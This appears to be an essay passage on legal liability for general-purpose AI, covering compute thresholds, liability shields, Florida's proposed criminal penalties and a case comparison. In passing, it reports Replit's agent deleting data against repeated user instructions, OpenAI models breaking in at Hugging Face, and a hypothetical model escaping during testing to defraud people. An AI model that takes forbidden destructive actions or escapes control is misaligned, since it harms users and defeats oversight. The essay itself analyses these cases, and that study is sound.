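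The two sets of duties can apply to the same technology at the same time. The maker of the chatbot's underlying model might have to test whether it can help with cyberattacks, while the delivery company has to test whether its screening system is fair. Each company is responsible for something it can actually control, which neither a law on uses nor a law on models would achieve alone. (The ban on undressing apps brings the two ideas into a single rule, by covering both intended purpose and foreseeable results.)

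### Computing power as a stand-in for capability

Computation isn't harmful in itself, so a compute threshold makes sense only if training with more compute usually produces a more capable model. The threshold is practical because a developer can estimate the number of operations before training starts, and two regulators who count them should get roughly the same total. Capability tests come later and are easier to dispute. Evaluations of GPT-6 Astra's hacking abilities, for example, differed.

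California legislators considered a more direct test of capability. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, an earlier draft covered a model if it exceeded 10²⁶ operations or met a condition based on its reasonably expected performance. The final bill replaced the performance condition with the $100 million cost condition. Developers could then be more certain which models the bill covered, but it could no longer cover a model that was unusually capable for its size.

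By December 2026 such models were common. Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that set performance records, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). In *backslashN's Shortform*, the LessWrong user backslashN (2026) points out that this figure includes the training that follows a model's initial training, so SB 53's broader count would not put those models over the threshold. In a reply there, Vladimir Nesov notes that "most" leaves room for larger models and suspects that Mythos and Fable used more.

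There was an earlier sign of this. Anthropic told a writer quoted in Willison (2025) that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars and was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model. By those figures, it would have fallen below SB 1047's thresholds for both cost and computing power.

The main reason is that developers keep finding more efficient ways to train. In 2025, Ball put the improvement at around 400% a year. Even if that only cuts the computing needed for a given result to a quarter each year, a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train one year would take 2.5 × 10²⁵ the next and about 6 × 10²⁴ the year after, which is below even the EU's threshold.

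Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish blamed SB 53's reliance on a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs for leaving the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models outside regulation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic called the threshold a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than they do.

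Lowering the threshold tenfold would help only briefly. If the computing needed falls to a quarter of its previous level each year, after about twenty months the new threshold would be as outdated as the old one is now. Ball also describes the opposite problem, in which a fixed threshold covers more and more ordinary models as computing gets cheaper, and eventually covers smaller firms that cannot afford to comply. The same threshold can therefore miss models from the most efficient laboratory while covering an unremarkable model that a company builds with older methods.

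Other measurements from training have similar weaknesses. OpenAI's chief scientist proposed limits based partly on *pretraining loss*, which measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that this measure does not reflect the second stage, when developers use reinforcement learning to teach the model to solve problems and write code. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Anthropic wants to evaluate finished models instead, with independent evaluators taking part. These evaluations would include whether models can evade monitoring and how much they contribute to building new AI systems.

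Newsom's objection to measuring danger by size has therefore proved largely sound, although he went on to sign a law with the same threshold. Compute is still useful for deciding which developers must test their models, because a regulator has to decide that before the tests take place. But falling below the threshold is poor evidence that a model is safe. The EU's version is better than California's because the Commission can extend the rules to a capable model that used less compute, but this works only if the Commission finds out about the model in time.

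### A shield for developers or penalties for them

SB 53 and the AI Act's rules on models do not settle who should compensate victims when a user does harm with a chatbot. Two American proposals would settle this in nearly opposite ways.

Ball proposes a voluntary scheme in which the government would authorise several competing private bodies to oversee AI developers. A developer that joined one and met its heightened standard of care would be protected from *tort* claims (civil claims for compensation) over its customers' misuse of its models. The protection would not cover the developer's own accidents. For example, Ball thought OpenAI should probably be liable if one of its models escaped during testing and started defrauding people. The Hugging Face break-in a year later was a similar accident.

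Ball gives two main reasons for the shield. One is that AI will become a basic technology like electricity or the telephone system. A power company can be liable for a fire started by a badly maintained line, but not for a customer's misuse of electricity. The other is that litigation is an expensive and erratic way to govern. He notes that about half of the money awarded in American tort cases reaches the victims, compared with an estimated 85% under the federal programme for vaccine injuries. Most cases are dismissed or settled, so they set few precedents to show other companies what careful behaviour is.

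The comparison with electricity is only partly convincing. A power company cannot tell whether its current runs a fridge or a burglar's drill, but a chatbot's provider can often tell how its product is being used. As Ball says, utilities enjoy their protection in heavily regulated industries, so his proposal depends on whether the private bodies would be strict enough. Developers could choose among these bodies, which might therefore compete for members by demanding less. Ball recognises this danger and includes safeguards against it.

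His bargain is still better than the protection Congress gave gun makers in 2005, because developers would have to accept oversight in return. Victims of misuse would be worse off, though. They could still sue the user, but they might recover little or nothing if that user is dead, in prison or penniless.

By contrast, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced in September 2026 that he would seek criminal penalties for technology companies whose AI products aid or abet crimes. *Florida AG Seeks Criminal Penalties For Chatbot Companies Abetting Crimes* (Reynolds, 2026) reports that a company would be liable if its AI product took part in a crime, even if the company only distributed the product. The plan targets companies with "practical control" over the product's design, training, deployment and safety settings. They could face heavy fines, payments to victims, a court-appointed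 monitor and suspension of their activity in Florida. The legislature is unlikely to consider the plan before its regular session begins in March.

Uthmeier's focus on practical control makes sense, because a company that chooses the safety settings can usually prevent more harm than one that only resells access. But as reported, the plan does not require the company to have intended the crime, known about it or been careless. If the final bill omits all three requirements, a company with excellent safeguards could be convicted because one user got past them. That would be the harshest form of capability-based responsibility, and it would depart much further from *Smith & Wesson* than anything in SB 1047 does.

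It is also unclear what it means for a chatbot to participate in a crime. A chatbot that runs a fraud by itself arguably does, but one that only gives public facts to a criminal may not. "Practical control" could also have an unwelcome effect, because a company that publishes a model for download gives up control over its deployment and safety settings, and so might face less liability than one that keeps the model on its own computers and monitors it.

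Both proposals would make liability depend less on whether a developer took care in a particular case. Ball's shield could protect a certified developer that was careless on one occasion, while Florida's penalties could fall on a developer that was careful throughout. The approach in SB 1047 could avoid both results. The bill treated the quality of a developer's safety protocol, and how faithfully the developer followed it, as "relevant but not conclusive" evidence of reasonable care. Courts could treat certification by one of Ball's private bodies the same way. Accepting oversight would then help a developer's defense, but the developer could still be found liable if it ignored an obvious danger.

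## When other uses excuse a harmful one: the cases compared

Ball would shield developers from claims over their customers' misuse of AI because he expects AI to support practically everything people do, as the phone system does. OpenAI made a similar argument when it called ChatGPT a general-purpose tool, and the U.S. Supreme Court accepted one for Cox's internet service. Grimmelmann and Widder (2024), in *Moral and Legal Responsibility for General-Purpose Technologies*, find this *argument from generality* puzzling and ask why a technology's other uses should override the fact that some are harmful.

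In most of life, doing good elsewhere does not excuse doing harm. A surgeon who operates carelessly on one patient cannot excuse herself by pointing to a thousand she has cured. Yet, to use Ball's example, hardly anyone thinks that a phone company should compensate the victims of telephone fraud. Grimmelmann and Widder identify six factors that explain when it is persuasive to argue that a tool has many other uses. In the cases about guns, copyright and chatbots, defendants and their supporters have mostly relied on four claims: the provider cannot tell good uses from bad, restrictions would burden lawful users too much, the user chose to do harm, and the harm would have happened anyway.

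*Thorny Roses* (2023), a paper on language technology, defines dual use as the malicious reuse of something its makers developed without harmful intent, and excludes work whose primary use is harmful. This combines the maker's intent with something like the primary-purpose test. But calling a tool "dual-use" in this sense leaves open whether its makers should have done more to prevent the reuse.

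### Whether the provider can tell uses apart

For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 AI engineers. Those who worked furthest from any user were especially likely to call their work neutral. One compared himself to someone who makes pipe-making equipment, which a customer then uses to make gun barrels. "I don't know how I stop [harm], because I didn't make the gun," he said.

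If that is true, it is a good excuse. Someone who makes pipe machinery cannot know which pipes will become gun barrels, and could prevent that use only by refusing to supply plumbers as well. But some of the ignorance that Widder and Nafus found came from the way companies divide up work. An engineer who led a team making virtual-reality software for defence clients said that programme managers acted as a buffer between him and the users, which let him "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects". The company vetted its customers, so somebody there knew things that the engineers did not. Keeping engineers away from customers therefore does not excuse the company, though it may excuse an individual engineer who did not know.

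A chatbot's provider can see much more of how its product is used than a machinery maker can, but outsiders see very little. Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files are in the Computer*, point out that researchers can estimate how much of YouTube infringes copyright, because the videos and view counts are public. They cannot do this for a chatbot, whose answers normally go only to the user who asked. AI companies say that misuse is rare, and they may be right, but they hold most of the data needed to check. A company that relies on this defence should publish the figures.

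### What restrictions cost lawful users

The computer scientist Ed Felten coined the phrase "Fallacy of the Almost-General-Purpose Computer" for the idea that engineers could build a computer that does everything except a few forbidden things. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) applies this criticism to generative AI. Nobody can design a bioweapon with a toaster because a toaster does almost nothing except toast bread, whereas the flexibility that makes a computer useful for so many things also lets people misuse it.

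Restrictions can also take a tool away from people who use it lawfully. This happened when GitHub, a site where programmers share code, took down youtube-dl, a program for downloading YouTube videos, over a complaint that it broke copy protection. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) recounts that GitHub restored it after a public outcry, apparently on legal advice that the program did not break copy protection as the law defines it.

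*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that rushed responses to new technology are more dangerous than the technology itself. But it proposes that society rely instead on general law, which includes compensation for people who suffer harm. Its argument therefore opposes special burdens on AI companies but does not support a special exemption for them.

What lawful users would lose is a good reason to keep a general-purpose tool available, but a much weaker reason to supply it without safeguards. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* says that no single method will block every harmful use, but that people can constrain particular ones. The loss to lawful users also depends heavily on which use is blocked. They would lose very little from a ban on digitally undressing strangers, whereas a chatbot that refused to discuss poisons would fail toxicologists, novelists and the parents of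 small children. For much the same reason, Anthropic tells Claude not to regard an unhelpful answer as automatically safe. A provider can therefore have a strong excuse for one harmful use of its product and almost none for another.

### The user's choice and the available alternatives

According to *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), people usually hold the operator responsible for what a mere tool does, such as an old car, a refrigerator or a gun. They sometimes blame the manufacturer instead when the machine doesn't work as specified. The user-intent test rests on a similar idea.

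But the user's choice cannot explain why *other* uses matter. Someone who buys a device that only opens other people's locks also chooses to commit burglary, and that doesn't excuse the seller. Nor does it help to claim that the harm would have happened anyway, because a burglar might be able to buy the device from a rival whether or not it had lawful uses. Both claims may reduce a supplier's share of the blame, but they would do so equally for a tool whose only use is criminal. Only the difficulty of telling uses apart and the burden on lawful users explain why a tool's generality should matter.

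The user's choice is also a weak excuse for something the provider should have guarded against. Cooper and Grimmelmann give the example of a credit card processor that loses its customers' data to a hacker. It cannot defend itself by saying that hackers are not typical users, because people expect it to design its system to resist them. Cooper and Grimmelmann think that whether AI companies should have a similar obligation is a policy question that depends on costs and benefits. They are unimpressed by companies that point to terms of service forbidding misuse, and compare them to the police officer in *Casablanca* who claims to be shocked to find gambling in a casino.

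Trusilo (2024), in *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility*, argues that people who develop and supply AI are morally responsible for any use they could reasonably foresee, including military use of civilian systems. This goes too far if foresight alone is enough, since every knife maker can foresee stabbings. The argument is more convincing if responsibility also requires that the developer could have done something about the use without an unreasonable burden.

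Sometimes the user has not chosen the harm. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) considers a copyright regime that treats AI systems as creative tools like Photoshop and holds users responsible for whatever they generate, but says this might be unfair to users whose system copied its training material without their asking. Even when users choose, the tool may influence the choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* gives the example of a search engine, which affects what people see by ranking some results above others.

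### Two invented tools

As an invented example, suppose that tool A has 1,000 users, 90% of whom use it to do harm, and tool B has 500 million users, 0.001% of whom do. A has 900 harmful users and B has 5,000. Suppose also that half of A's harmful users and 95% of B's could have got equally good help elsewhere. That leaves 450 users of A and 250 of B who can do harm only because the tool exists. If B's provider adds a safeguard that stops 80% of those 250, 50 remain.

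| | Tool A | Tool B | Where the number matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of users who do harm | 90% | 0.001% | Capability-based theories that go by what a tool mostly does, and the primary-purpose test |
| Harmful users | 900 | 5,000 | Capability-based theories that go by what a tool can do |
| Harmful users with no equal alternative | 450 | 250 | Judging how much difference the tool made |
| The same, after B adds its safeguard | 450 | 50 | Judging whether the provider took enough care |
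| Lawful users | 100 | 499,995,000 | Judging what a ban would cost |

B looks much better than A by the share of harmful users, much worse by their number, and better again once we allow for alternatives. None of these numbers is decisive under an intent-based theory. A's 90% is strong evidence of what its maker wants, as the quantities of morphine were in *Direct Sales*. But if A's maker designed the tool for locksmiths and has no idea that criminals are buying it, the maker is innocent under such a theory. If B's provider secretly hopes that its 5,000 harmful users will succeed and encourages them, the provider is guilty even though they are a tiny fraction of its customers.

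The last row of the table shows why a ban makes sense for A and not for B. Banning A would stop 450 people from doing harm and take the tool away from 100 lawful users. Banning B would stop 250 and take it away from nearly 500 million, or about two million lawful users for each harmful one. B's safeguard would affect far fewer lawful users. Even if it wrongly refused one in every thousand, that would be about 500,000 people, and it would stop 200 harmful users, which is 2,500 wrongful refusals for each harmful user stopped. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the 200 would have done. It would be if they were planning mass poisonings, but not if they were forging bus tickets. Anthropic's list of factors for Claude to weigh includes the severity and breadth of a harm, as well as its probability and whether the information is freely available.

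The number of harmful users with no alternative also depends on what other providers do. Suppose that the 4,750 who could have got help elsewhere would all have gone to rival chatbots without safeguards. B's provider alone could stop only 200 people. But a law requiring the same safeguard on every chatbot would stop 4,000 of the 5,000, assuming that anyone stopped on one chatbot would be stopped on all of them. Each provider can truthfully say that its own refusal would change little, even though the providers together supply nearly all the help. The claim that the harm would have happened anyway is therefore a much better defence for one company than an argument against regulating all of them. If the alternative were a public library, a law on chatbots would stop no more people than B's provider could alone.

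### What counts as the tool

Suppose all 5,000 of B's harmful users rely on one feature that only 6,000 people use. Harmful users are still 0.001% of B's users, but they are 83% of the feature's users, nearly as high a share as A's. B then passes the primary-purpose test only if we treat the whole product, rather than the feature, as the tool.

Patent courts have considered whether a program's lawful uses excuse an infringing feature. *Lucent v. Gateway* (2009) concerned a patented way of filling in forms, which Microsoft Outlook used in its tool for picking dates from a calendar. Outlook had many lawful uses, but the date-picker was suitable only for infringement. The court judged the date-picker alone, because otherwise a company could escape liability by surrounding an infringing feature with innocent ones. The treatise chapter *Contributory Infringement Under §271(c)* describes similar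 reasoning about disc drives in an earlier federal appeals court case, *Ricoh v. Quanta*.

In *Fujitsu Limited v. Netgear Inc* (2010), the Federal Circuit applied this approach even to a feature that users could turn off. Netgear sold wireless networking products that could break messages into fragments by a patented method. The court treated fragmentation as a "separate and distinct" feature and judged it apart from the rest of the product. Netgear pointed out that more than 40% of the available settings caused no fragmentation. The court replied that being able to turn a feature off does not give that feature a lawful use.

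But the patent owner also had to prove that customers had used the feature, which was off by default. It had customer-service records showing this for only four models, so its contributory infringement claim failed for all the others. Judging the feature alone made it easier to show that the tool had no lawful use, but the court did not treat the capability to infringe as proof of infringement.

A date-picker is easy to separate from the rest of Outlook, but no such boundary separates a chatbot's ability to explain how to pick a lock from its other abilities. A court or regulator might judge any of at least four things.

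The broadest is the *model*, the trained system underneath. At this level almost any general-purpose AI passes the primary-purpose test, because it has so many lawful uses. Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2025) argue that generality and adaptability make general-purpose AI a poor target for regulation. But a model is less neutral than a Betamax video recorder. As Cooper and Grimmelmann explain, a Betamax recorded every programme equally well, whereas a model may be able to reproduce an article it has memorised but not one it hasn't. A model's capability is also partly a matter of probability, since the same request might produce a copied passage one time in ten.

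The *product* includes the model and everything the provider puts around it, such as filters on requests and answers. Two companies can build products on the same model, where one product reproduces memorised articles and the other blocks them. We can credit the second company for its filter only if we judge the product rather than the model alone.

A *feature* is narrower, and the result may depend on which measure of use one accepts. Judged by actual use, the main purpose of Grok's image-editing feature in its first days was making sexualised pictures if the higher of the two estimates is right, but not necessarily if the lower one is.

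The narrowest choice is to treat a single conversation as the tool. On that definition, the main use of the conversation in which the accused Florida gunman allegedly planned the attack was harmful. But any misused tool fails the primary-purpose test if we count only the misuse, as a kitchen knife would if we counted only a stabbing. The test then adds nothing to what we already know about the user. The conversation is still the right thing to examine when deciding what the provider knew and whether it should have refused.

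The reason for excusing general-purpose tools suggests how to choose among these levels. If other uses matter because a restriction would sacrifice them, they should excuse a harmful use only when the provider cannot restrict that use without losing many of the others. Microsoft could have removed the date-picker and kept Outlook's email, so the email was no reason to excuse the date-picker. xAI could block requests to undress people and still let users edit holiday photographs. On this reasoning, the relevant tool is the smallest part that the provider can restrict separately without unreasonably burdening lawful users.

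A drawback of this rule is that a company could benefit from designing a product whose parts are hard to separate, so a court would have to consider whether the company could reasonably have designed it differently. For a model that anyone can download, the court would have to consider what the provider could have restricted before release, because little can be restricted afterwards.

### The eight cases side by side

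| Case | User's intent | Maker's intent | Maker's knowledge | Main use | Continuing control | Who answered for the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guns (*Smith & Wesson*) | Criminal, for traffickers and cartels | To sell guns | Some unidentified dealers broke the law | Lawful | None over guns already sold | Not the makers |
| Sugar and morphine | Criminal | Sugar: to sell goods. Morphine: to promote illegal sales | Sugar: assumed. Morphine: official warnings and huge orders | Lawful | Could refuse the next order | The morphine wholesaler, but not the sugar sellers |
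| Video recorders and internet access | Mostly lawful | To sell a lawful product or service | Sony: general. Cox: notices about particular connections | Lawful | Sony: none. Cox: could disconnect subscribers | Neither company |
| Nmap under German law | Defence or attack | To help with security | Some users are criminals | Lawful | None after download | Nobody: the law did not cover the people who complained |
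| Grok's image editing | To get the picture, often a sexualised one | To offer general editing | Misuse was predictable and soon visible | Harmless for Grok as a whole, disputed for the feature | Extensive | Regulators opened investigations |
| ChatGPT and the shootings | Murder, according to the plaintiffs | No evidence of wanting violence | Florida: no sign that staff read the chats in time. British Columbia: staff discussed the account | Harmless | Extensive | Civil suits against OpenAI were pending |
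| Replit's agent | To keep the data | To provide a useful agent | Such accidents were foreseeable | Harmless | Considerable | No court ruled, but Replit promised compensation |
| SB 1047 | Not decisive | Not decisive | Developers would have had to test for dangers | Not decisive | Developers would have had to be able to shut models down | Nobody, because Newsom vetoed the bill |

No court in these cases held a supplier responsible merely because its product could do harm. The morphine wholesaler had encouraged a doctor to buy far more than his patients could need. Grokster lost in the Supreme Court because it had pursued Napster's users. Even SB 1047 would have penalised developers for breaking their duties, not for the power of their models. A lawful main use was not a complete defence either, since the wholesaler was held responsible even though morphine's main use is to relieve pain.

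The cases differ most in how much knowledge matters. Cox was not liable even though it received more than 160,000 notices about particular connections, whereas Britain's hacking law can make a supplier guilty of supplying an article it believes is likely to be used in a crime. In the Tumbler Ridge suits, the negligence claim may depend on what OpenAI's staff knew about one account. These results are less inconsistent than they look, because knowledge of a danger can be evidence of carelessness without being evidence that the supplier wanted to help the wrongdoer.

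The cases also differ in how much control providers keep over their products after release. Gun makers, Sony and the developers of nmap had little or no control once users had the products. Cox could disconnect its subscribers but still won, so under American copyright law a provider is not liable merely because it could stop misuse. Under the EU ban on undressing apps, that power matters much more. OpenAI and xAI have more control than Cox did, but American courts have not yet decided how much this matters outside copyright.

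Replit's agent is the only case in the table in which the user wanted to prevent the harm. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* describes the usual view of tools, which would hold the manufacturer responsible here because the machine departed from its specification. That view works well for a refrigerator, which has its intended temperature listed in the manual. But an agent that can attempt almost any task has no comparable list of what it may delete, so most of its specification comes from the user's instructions, and Lemkin had repeatedly told Replit's agent not to change anything.
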